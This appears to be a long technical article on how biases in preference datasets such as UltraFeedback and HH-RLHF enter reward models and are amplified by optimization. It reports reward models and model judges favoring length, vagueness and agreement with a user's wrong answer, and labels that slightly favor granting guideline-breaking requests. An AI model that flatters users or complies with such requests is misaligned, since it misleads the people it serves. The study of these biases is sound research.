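In Community Alignment, annotators' preferences about relevance can look like preferences about values. The 34-point penalty for emphasizing sustainability seems to be an example, because the model that wrote the responses had to express diverse values and often included one where the request didn't call for it, as with the beginner's website. Responses also won more often when they did not emphasize community ties (+20 points) or technological solutions (+19 points), or when they avoided an economic framing (+14 points). Responses that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details lost 25 points. It is hard to think of an ideology that opposes all of these themes, but someone who wants practical advice could find each of them irrelevant. Direct, practical answers without ethical or social critique gained 36 points.

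Irrelevance probably doesn't fully explain the penalty for sustainability, because the penalty varies with annotators' politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimate an average coefficient of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about 10 percent of annotators favor responses that emphasize sustainability. Annotators who care about the environment may find sustainability relevant more often, but even then their values affect the label.

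One of the printed examples is also less clear-cut than the website. A user asked what was driving the growth of remote work. The rejected response pointed to environmental concerns and the chosen one to well-being and work-life balance. Environmental concerns are a possible but less convincing answer. Annotators also favored, by 17 points, traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. The strength of this preference varied by country, which looks more like a real difference in values.

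A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers about making a house more energy-efficient. Movva and colleagues recommend generating responses that guard against such associations. For sustainability, a developer could add questions about energy or waste that can't be answered well without discussing the environment, and have annotators compare answers that discuss it with answers that don't.

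## UltraFeedback: what changes when a model writes the labels

GPT-4 wrote all the labels in UltraFeedback, whereas people wrote most of the labels discussed so far. A model doesn't get bored or skip the end of a long response, so its labels might contain fewer careless errors. But any bias GPT-4 has can affect every label in the dataset, and there are no other annotators whose different biases might offset it.

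### From prompts to ratings

Cui and colleagues picked prompts that would test four abilities: following instructions, being helpful, being truthful and being honest about uncertainty.

| Source | Prompts | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 20,000 | Users' conversations with ChatGPT |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | Instructions that a language model made more complex |
| UltraChat | 10,000 | Conversations generated by a language model |
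| FLAN | Most of the remaining 24,000 | Academic language tasks, including 3,000 that call for step-by-step reasoning |
| TruthfulQA | The whole test | Factual questions that invite common misconceptions |
| FalseQA | The training set | Questions that assume something false |

Four models answered each prompt. Each model first received a hidden instruction, such as to admit what it didn't know or to end with its confidence as a percentage. These instructions made the responses differ in ways the labeling model could then favor or penalize.

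GPT-4 rated the responses in two separate steps. In one step, it read all four responses at once and scored them from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities, using a description of what each score means and giving reasons. In the other, it read one response at a time, wrote advice as a teacher would, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

Detail can affect a rating that isn't supposed to measure it, as an example in Cui and colleagues' paper shows. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 scored four responses of about 45, 100, 185 and 285 words for following the instruction, and gave them 3, 4, 5 and 5. It marked down the two shorter ones for lacking detail, although the user hadn't asked for any. GPT-4 wrote the 100-word response, so in this case it rated two open models above itself.

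### Turning ratings into pairs

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected response, so developers must convert these ratings into pairs. Suppose GPT-4 rates four answers to a medical question. A is short and correct, B is a long, friendly guide with a doubtful claim, C is mediocre, and D doesn't answer the question. The ratings below are made up.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
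|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

A wins if a developer averages the scores for the four qualities, but B wins if they use the overall score. Both methods use UltraFeedback, but only the first teaches a model to prefer the correct answer. The choice of rejected response also matters. Pairing A with D mostly teaches a model to answer the question, whereas pairing A with B teaches it to put accuracy ahead of friendliness.

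Cui and colleagues used the averages and compared every response with every other. Four responses make six pairs, or about 384,000 for the whole dataset. Their training set has 340,025, and most of the missing 11 percent are probably ties. They also kept some information about how far apart the ratings were, by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin grows with the difference in ratings, so the reward model has to produce a larger score gap between A and D than between A and B to reach the same loss.

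To compare the two rules, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model with the averages and another with the overall scores, adding the same human-labeled datasets to both. On web-based answers kept out of training, the model trained with averages matched people's choices 65.2 percent of the time, and the one trained with overall scores 62.0 percent. On three other test sets, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate qualities is more precise, or that GPT-4 scores more consistently when given all four responses at once. A third possibility is that some of the overall scores were wrong.

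### The error in the overall scores

Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing training data, noticed the problem while browsing the highest-rated responses, some of which had a score of 10 next to a very negative critique. dvsrepo (2023) explained in a GitHub bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, that responses with scores of 1 or less had ended up with high scores such as 10 or 8. In the made-up example, D's score of 1 could become 10, so the response that didn't answer the question would win.

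Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, or 3 percent of the prompts, but the errors were concentrated among the responses that appeared to be the best. Another contributor to the bug report ran a sentiment classifier on the critiques and found about 1,800 responses with a score of 10 and a negative critique. Only about 10,000 prompts had a winner that scored around 9 or higher, so nearly a fifth of the winners in that range may have been among the worst responses in the dataset.

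That count is rough because the program made mistakes. It classified one critique as positive with 99 percent confidence, although the critique faulted a model for failing to follow the instruction and providing no output.

This error turned terrible responses into clear winners, whereas random label flips would have affected close calls and clear cases alike. As a result, a developer who tried to improve the data by keeping only pairs with a high-scoring winner would have made the problem worse.

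The bug report proposed finding the affected scores and dividing them by 10. For its own model, Notus, Argilla instead changed the conversion rule, forming new pairs from the average ratings rather than the overall score. Zephyr is an open chatbot trained by the same method on pairs based on the overall score. Argilla reports that Notus beat Zephyr on two benchmarks and matched it on a third. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the error, because the new rule also changes the winner in cases like A and B, where both scores are correct.

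### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback's second known defect is that its prompts include questions from TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark. Training on UltraFeedback therefore exposes a model to the benchmark's questions and to GPT-4's judgments of which answers are good. In the Hugging Face discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert warned that this probably gave Zephyr and a model under development at the research institute AI2 an unrealistic boost. Cui and colleagues had removed 48 prompts that overlapped with three of their own test sets, and they advised other researchers to check for overlap with the test sets they use. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo names two versions without the TruthfulQA questions, one from AI2 and one from Argilla.

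The boost from contamination may be smaller than feared. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train five copies of the same Llama model, each on a different preference dataset. UltraFeedback raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 50.3 percent, while Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks, raised it to 56.2 percent. Training on code is unlikely to have corrected the model's misconceptions, so a higher TruthfulQA score after preference training is weak evidence that the dataset was contaminated or that the model became more truthful.

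### Agreement with people, by kind of prompt

Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort UltraFeedback's prompts by task. It classed 49 percent as requests for information, and only a few percent each as editing, role play, brainstorming and planning. The dataset therefore provides much less evidence of what GPT-4 rewards in role play than in answers to requests for information.

Cui and colleagues report average ratings for each model and each quality, but they don't break down ratings, lengths or errors by prompt source. The closest they come is comparing GPT-4's judgments with people's on test prompts from two of the sources. Three students compared responses from a chatbot trained with UltraFeedback to those from GPT-3.5, and the table shows how the chatbot did.

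| Test prompts | Judge | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-4 | 57.1% | 8.8% | 34.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | Majority of people | 68.1% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| UltraChat | GPT-4 | 61.0% | 17.1% | 21.9% |
| UltraChat | Majority of people | 46.3% | 19.5% | 34.1% |

GPT-4 and the students gave the chatbot similar average win rates across these and a third test set, 67 and 64 percent respectively. But GPT-4 was harsher than the students on complex instructions and more generous on general conversation. Each row covers fewer than 100 pairs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

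GPT-4 and the students agreed fairly well on writing and questions of fact, but less well on reasoning (code, mathematics and logic), where GPT-4 called fewer ties and more losses for the chatbot than the students did. An expert then worked out the correct answers and counted a tie whenever both responses were right or both were wrong. The result was 42.1 percent wins, 26.3 percent ties and 31.6 percent losses, much closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's. These percentages match 8, 5 and 6 out of 19, so the sample was probably 19 questions or a small multiple. GPT-4 seems to have picked winners for reasons other than correctness, which is a problem if its labels are meant to teach a model to reason.

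On a larger sample of 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7 percent of the time, while the students agreed with each other about 56 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 is at least as good as one more human annotator. With ties allowed, chance agreement is 33 percent, so GPT-4's figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40, compared with 0.26 between HH-RLHF's workers and Anthropic's researchers. The two kappas aren't a fair comparison of the datasets, though, because the responses in HH-RLHF's pairs are much more alike and so harder to tell apart.

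A test of label noise by Shen and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason. They reversed 30 percent of the labels in each dataset before training reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 93 percent of its best accuracy on UltraFeedback but only 79 percent on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's labels may already have contained more errors, as Shen and colleagues suggest, or UltraFeedback's responses may differ so clearly that a model needs fewer correct labels to learn the pattern.

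### Agreement with other models

Djuhera and colleagues also checked UltraFeedback's labels with a reward model called FsfairX, which scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Dong and colleagues, who built FsfairX, included UltraFeedback in their training data, although Djuhera and colleagues call the model independent.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) provides a cleaner check by rescoring 500 random pairs with a reward model trained without UltraFeedback. Its scores matched the labels on 73.0 percent of the pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so the other 27 percent of labels aren't necessarily wrong.

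A scorer trained to judge safety agreed with only 45.2 percent of the labels, slightly but significantly below chance. *Helpful or Safe?* takes this as a sign that UltraFeedback favors helpfulness over safety. The evidence for that is thin, because Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety conversations, and a safety score is little help in judging which of two explanations of photosynthesis is better. The scorer may also give higher scores to less detailed responses, whatever the subject. A better test would use only pairs where one response could do harm.

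### Detail and padding

UltraFeedback's responses average 305 tokens, compared with 95 in the helpful half of HH-RLHF, so length could influence the labels more. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that model annotators can favor longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) investigates what such annotators are rewarding when they favor longer responses.

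"Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations" assumes that a response's quality is the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities like correctness, consistency and politeness, which don't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Longer responses usually have more information mass.

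To test this, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer the same prompts in different ways and had it compare each version with its ordinary answer. Tripling the length by repeating the ordinary answer lowered the win rate below the 50 percent baseline. Padding an answer with broad, unrelated details also lowered it. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one reduced it. Asking for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical raised it to 70 percent.

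GPT-4 can recognize crude padding, so its preference looks more reasonable than a pure length bias. But conditional entropy doesn't distinguish true details from invented ones, so a response could gain information mass by making things up. More information also isn't always what the user wants. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words that discussed how context matters, while people preferred a much shorter one.

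### What a difference from people means

People also favor longer answers, as the votes in Chatbot Arena and the ratings in PRISM showed. If the chosen responses in a model-labeled dataset are longer than the rejected ones, the model may have introduced a new artifact or reproduced a human preference. To tell which, researchers have to compare human and model labels on the same responses.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, provide a method for this. They assume that

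judge's score = β × people's score + γ × feature

where the judge is a language model and the feature could be length, sentiment or creativity. The sign of γ is easy to misread. Suppose people's score rises by 0.5 with each standard deviation of length, β is 1 and γ is −0.2. The judge's score then rises by 0.3. The coefficient is negative even though the judge prefers longer responses. It means that when people like two responses equally, the judge favors the shorter one.

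The sign also changes during the calculation. Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model by predicting people's ratings from the judge's score, which rearranges the formula:

people's score = (judge's score − γ × feature) / β

In this regression, the feature's coefficient is −γ/β. If β is positive, a judge that overvalues length has a positive γ and therefore a negative coefficient for length. For pairs, if a high score means that the second response wins, the feature has to be the second response's length minus the first's, or the sign flips again.

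Maia Polo and colleagues applied the method to six model judges, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and a second benchmark, and found that the judges differed systematically from people. Their predictions of people's ratings improved even when they set γ to zero, so part of the gap comes from how decisive a judge is, or how often it calls a tie, rather than from which features it rewards. GPT-4's tendency to avoid ties on reasoning questions looks like an example.

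They also argue that developers should correct a judge only where its preferences differ from people's, because removing a preference that both share would move the judge further from human opinion. This makes sense if the goal is to match people. It makes less sense where people make mistakes, such as overlooking a factual error in a confident answer, because a judge that disagrees with them there may be right.

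Model annotators seem to replace some human artifacts with their own. GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but its disagreements don't cancel out, because the same model labels every pair. The Tulu 3 mixture's labels, mostly from the later model GPT-4o, slightly favor granting requests that break content guidelines, unlike the human labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

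### Later datasets and their checks

Some later projects simplified UltraFeedback's procedure. In a tutorial for distilabel, its software for building such datasets, Argilla asks the model for one overall rating instead of four separate ones, to save on requests. With only that rating, nobody can tell whether a response won because it was truthful or because it was friendly.

Djuhera and colleagues instead added more checks when they built UltraMix, a dataset of pairs selected from UltraFeedback, the Tulu 3 mixture, HelpSteer and two other collections. A language model rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and FsfairX had to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The first version had 170,000 pairs, and models trained on it did worse on tests of coding and instruction-following than models trained on the full Tulu 3 mixture.

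The filter changed the balance between domains. Requests for information made up 49 percent of the Tulu 3 mixture but only 29 percent of the filtered data, while mathematics rose from 5 to 25 percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives the Tulu 3 figures as 38 and 17 percent, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 pairs on code and mathematics, followed by 3,000 pairs on information requests and reasoning tasks whose prompts had scored slightly lower. All eight models they trained had higher average scores with the final version than with the Tulu 3 mixture, although the final version had 30 percent fewer pairs.

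These gains show that the selection is useful, but not that the labels are right in each domain, because the same reward model, FsfairX, checked all of them. The problem is clearest in code. FsfairX agreed with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs more often than with those in the other datasets, perhaps because syntax errors are easy to spot. Yet in some of these pairs, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments.

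## How the patterns enter reward models

If a reward model trains on enough pairs where the chosen program differs from the rejected one only in having more comments, it will score commented code higher, even if whoever built the dataset cared only about whether the program works.

### Why any predictive feature counts

Training gives weight to a feature whenever it helps to predict which response won. Suppose a reward model's score includes a weight w for length, and d is how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one. Each pair then changes w in proportion to

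(1 − p) × d

where p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the recorded choice. A longer chosen response raises the weight, a shorter one lowers it, and unexpected choices have the largest effect. If lengths always differ by one unit and the longer response wins 60 percent of the time, the weight settles at about 0.4, where the model predicts exactly 60 percent.

Suppose annotators want complete answers, and every complete answer in the dataset is also longer than its rival. A reward model that scores length will then predict the labels as well as one that scores completeness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of preference data. Many reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a feature nobody wanted can fit the labels as well as one that matters. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.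 A developer needs pairs in which the longer answer is less complete, for example because it omits the main point.

Accuracy on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem, because those pairs usually contain the same correlation as the training pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) makes the broader point that learned rewards can be nearly perfect on a test set while relying on features that merely correlate with the right ones.

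People's goals are another complication because they can affect both what people ask and which response they choose. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as confounding, which researchers have to adjust for before they can say how a feature affects preferences. HH-RLHF is a clear example because its two halves have different prompts and different instructions for choosing a response. Most datasets don't record the user's goal.

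Some methods avoid these limits by making assumptions. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), for example, assumes that a response depends on the intention in the prompt and on "context-free" factors, and trains the reward model to favor responses that fit the intention. But length doesn't belong entirely to either group, because some users explicitly ask for long answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. The right weight for length therefore probably varies by request.

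### When one weight has to serve two domains

The numbers in this illustration are made up. Suppose 70 percent of a dataset's pairs come from chat, where an extra unit of length adds 0.4 to the score difference (measured in logits, the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula). The longer response then wins 60 percent of the time. The other 30 percent come from code, where an extra unit of length subtracts 0.2 and the longer response wins 45 percent of the time. A reward model with a single weight for length learns roughly the average:

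0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.22

The reward model predicts that the longer response will win 55 percent of the time in both chat and code. This is slightly too low for chat. For code, annotators more often chose the shorter program, but the reward model scores the longer of two otherwise equal programs higher.

If the length gap were the same size in both domains, code would have to supply about two-thirds of the pairs before the weight fell to zero. If code pairs differed by two units instead of one, each would count about four times as much, and the weight would fall to about 0.02 with no change in the mixture. The number of pairs from each domain therefore doesn't reliably predict which domain's preferences a reward model will learn.

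A larger reward model doesn't have to average preferences across domains. In the Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model couldn't distinguish rich applicants from poor ones, so it couldn't treat them differently. But a request for code is usually obvious from the prompt, so a model that reads the prompt along with the response can learn to weight the same feature differently in chat and in code, as a regression can with an interaction term.

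*MiCRo* (2025) builds this ability into the reward model. It uses several scoring functions, and the prompt determines how much each one counts:

P(A chosen over B) = Σ weightₖ(prompt) × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

In the illustration, one function could have a length weight of 0.4 and another −0.2, and the model could use the second almost exclusively for code prompts. *MiCRo* is meant for groups of people with different preferences, but the formula works equally well for domains.

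An ordinary reward model can learn the same thing if enough code pairs differ in length and training continues long enough to achieve a small reduction in loss. In the illustration, using two weights instead of one lowers the average loss only from 0.687 to 0.678. A model trained on a small dataset or for a short time could easily fail to achieve that reduction.

Researchers can test whether a reward model has learned to weigh length differently in chat and code by lengthening responses in both domains without changing their content and measuring how much the scores change. Scores that rise in chat and fall in code would show that it has. High accuracy on code wouldn't show this, because a model could identify which programs work and still favor the longer of two working programs.

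### Length, hedging and agreement in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran half of this test on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the padded answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the original.

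Answer length affected the judgments of all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. An older model from the open-source project OpenAssistant did no better than chance when the answers were concise, but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

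However, one of the newer models still tended to score longer responses higher across the many kinds of request in RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. This would be consistent with separate weights for length that penalize it in mathematics and reward it elsewhere, but the correlation isn't adjusted for quality and combines responses to different prompts. Training only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can give all responses to essay questions high scores without preferring longer essays. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 in magnitude on general requests and 0.08 on mathematics.

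A reward model can also favor length without making many errors as a result. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model favored the longer option in a test of utilitarian judgments, and each additional token added 0.07 to 0.14 to the logit. Estimated accuracy for options of equal length was still within three points of the raw accuracy.

The other patterns that Fein and colleagues found are easier to connect to the labels. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained this phrase, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percent. HH-RLHF's workers showed the same preference when they rejected uncertain responses, but here the researchers knew which answers were right, so they could see that the preference reduced accuracy.

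The models also favored agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right and added an incorrect suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so 31 and 58 percent of the time, which suggests that the preference data and training method matter a lot.

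### Five features and the training data behind them

Bharadwaj and colleagues did more than most to trace such preferences to a dataset. They studied how four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, respond to length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs from several preference datasets.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it contained more of the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to contain less, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, a reward model couldn't favor one merely because it had been edited. Three people judged each pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the vagueness questions were about research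 on language processing.

They report how often the reward models chose the version with more of the feature, and how often that choice differed from the majority choice of the three people. They call the second figure miscalibration.

The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, their strongest preference in the study. But people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at around 15 percent. Length was a clearer problem, because the reward models chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 percent of the time.

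For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration exceeded 50 percent. People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9 percent of the time. The reward models chose it 47.5 percent of the time, so they failed to learn that people dislike jargon, though they didn't favor it. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49 percent of pairs, so the reward models' choices contained essentially no information about which version people would prefer.

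The training data help explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, when only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. Jargon probably accompanies expertise in ordinary responses, so annotators who wanted expert answers also chose jargon. When GPT-4o added jargon without adding expertise, people rejected it, but the reward models didn't distinguish it from jargon that came with expertise. This resembles the penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment, where annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant advice.

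For structure, the chosen response was the structured one 65.5 percent of the time, while the models preferred the structured response 89.5 percent of the time. The first figure is lower because ordinary pairs also differ in content, which dilutes the effect of structure. When the content was the same, people preferred structure about as strongly as the models did, so the gap doesn't show that training amplified the preference.

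The explanation works less well for vagueness. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with people's choices between the rewrites. If the labels didn't favor vague answers more than people do, the reward models' preference for them must come from somewhere else, perhaps the underlying language model or another feature that vague answers share.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges. These chose the more agreeable response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models were close to people on this feature, so a developer who replaces human labels with a language model's could introduce a preference for flattery.

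### What retraining changed

To check that the data were responsible, the researchers retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, mostly pairs with the feature added to the rejected response. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
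| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The apparent harm for structure and agreement could also be due to chance. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, and it lowered the RewardBench score by less than one point.

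This is good evidence that a fairly small number of pairs can change a reward model's preferences, but weaker evidence that the models learned what people dislike about vague writing. GPT-4o produced both the new training pairs and the test pairs with similar instructions, so the models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of being vague. Testing them on vague answers written by people would help settle this.

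### A reward model before and after HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained on web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the other on the same data plus HH-RLHF. The difference between them therefore measures fairly directly what HH-RLHF adds.

Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label every response in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used a regression with a separate constant for each pair to estimate how much each feature adds to a reward model's score. They call this estimate the feature's imprint.

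Harmlessness went from −0.85 without HH-RLHF to +2.09 with it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless response would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 30 percent of the time without HH-RLHF and 89 percent with it. Eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which lowers an eloquent response's win rate from 80 to 69 percent. HH-RLHF's labels are poor in many ways, but they moved this model toward what the workers had been asked to judge and away from style. The exact sizes of these effects depend on GPT-4 Turbo, since other language models sometimes assigned different features to the same text.

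The earlier reward model matched the workers' labels on 57 percent of pairs, and the later one matched them on 74 percent. On the remaining 26 percent, the later model scored the rejected response higher, even though its training data included HH-RLHF. On 8 percent of all pairs, the earlier model had matched the label and the later one didn't.

Revel and colleagues call the 26 percent "alignment resistance", but much of it probably reflects the labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the responses in 73 percent of pairs. Where it found one, it agreed with the worker on 86 percent of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the worker, but on only 34 percent of those where neither did. This could mean that the workers made mistakes or that the models share preferences that the workers didn't have. The same two explanations apply to the committee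 of reward models that found many HH-RLHF labels unreliable.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness hadn't changed. Agreement with the labels fell from 74 to 71 percent. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. Making the rejected response more positive multiplied the odds of a new error by 1.12, which would raise a 10 percent risk to about 11 percent. Oprea and Bâra similarly found that reward models for HH-RLHF slightly preferred longer and more positive responses, and warn that several weak preferences can add up when they favor the same response.

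### How the choice of dataset changes a reward model

In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained separate reward models on each of four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Models trained on UltraFeedback did best on chat, those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did best on safety, and those trained on HH-RLHF did best on reasoning, regardless of the number of training pairs. The results for chat and safety were similar for base models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding more pairs sometimes made the results worse.

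*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and a harder test, in which a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. "Focus" tests whether the response answers the user's question. The table shows the paper's best results for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Training data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
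|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mixture (270,000 pairs) | 75.4% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Skywork (80,000 pairs) | 62.5% | 38.1% | 66.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Both | 74.3% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The combined model scores close to the model trained on the better dataset for both factuality and focus. If each dataset had influenced the result in proportion to its size, the focus score would have been about 80 percent instead of 90.7. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn different things from different parts of a mixture. But this doesn't prove that it would learn opposite weights for the same feature, because Skywork may contain examples of a skill that the Tulu 3 mixture leaves out.

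A reward model gets some of its strengths from its base model as well as from its preference labels. On mathematics, a reward model built on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6 percent, higher than a 70-billion-parameter one built on Llama. Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model matters far more than the preference data in this domain. Some unwanted preferences may also come from the base model, which would make them hard to find by auditing the labels.

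Pooling domains can make small reward models worse. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on mathematics, science and coding. They then learned a weight for each vote, so that votes that helped in these domains counted more. This lowered the test loss by 15 percent, to 0.578. The unweighted model's loss must have been about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every response a 50 percent chance.

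The improvement shows that the votes contained information about science and code that ordinary training on the whole pool didn't extract. The weights can also reduce the influence of careless or automated votes, so the improvement doesn't show that training on other domains had given the model opposite preferences. Driss and colleagues needed 6,796 well-labeled pairs from the target domains to learn the weights.

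### What random noise does

The table shows the share of its best accuracy that each reward model kept when Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the training labels.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
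| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

HH-RLHF's large accuracy loss with Llama 2 disappears with the chat version, which Meta had already tuned partly on HH-RLHF. How well a reward model withstands noise therefore depends on what its base model has already learned, and a single figure is weak evidence of label quality. Still, HH-RLHF lost the most accuracy with the other three base models, which fits the other evidence that its labels are noisy.

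Random label flips reduce accuracy only slightly because they shrink a response's lead without reversing it. The predicted probabilities moved toward 50 percent, as the label-flip formula implies. For UltraFeedback, this brought them closer to the actual win rates. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been too confident.

### Surface cues in the tests themselves

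A high score in one domain of RewardBench 2 may also reflect a surface feature. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches text for such features, and it found strong ones in several parts of this benchmark. In the safety questions, every response with a certain type of apologetic refusal was the correct one, because Malik and colleagues gave each question one response that declines the request and three that comply. A reward model that favors any apology, including one that learned from HH-RLHF to reward apologies for not understanding, would do very well on these questions. The safety gain that followed the reversal of Arena's votes against refusals was measured on the same questions.

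In the focus questions, the strongest cues were length and formatting, which appeared mostly in the wrong responses. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate features and found none that significantly separated right from wrong responses. The leading reward model in Malik and colleagues' comparison scored 98.4 percent on focus, 96.7 on safety and 66.3 on precise instructions. Following precise instructions may be harder to judge, but the ranking would also make sense if surface cues had raised the other two scores.

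## How optimization enlarges the patterns in the trained model

A weak preference in a reward model can become a strong habit in the policy. Training maximizes the average score minus η times the policy's divergence from the starting model. For each prompt, the policy that does this best, in the form that Lamparth and colleagues give, is

π(response) = π₀(response) × exp(r / η) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for the response, r is the score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

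In the pooled example of chat and code, the reward model learned a length weight of 0.22, so it predicted that annotators would prefer the longer of two responses 55 percent of the time if they differed only by one unit of length. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, setting η to 0.1 makes the longer one e^(0.22/0.1), or about 9, times as likely as the shorter one after training, which is a split of 90 to 10. An η of 1 would have reproduced the annotators' split of 55 to 45.

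The same thing happens across the whole range of lengths. Suppose the starting model's response lengths are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. Multiplying that distribution by exp(2.2 × length) raises its average by 2.2 standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged, so the tuned model's average response is longer than nearly 99 percent of the starting model's.

This calculation assumes that the score keeps rising with length at the same rate, even for responses much longer than any in the training pairs. It also assumes that the rest of the score is unrelated to length, and that training reaches the optimum. A real reward model would probably penalize a rambling response that was pages long, and developers usually stop training early.

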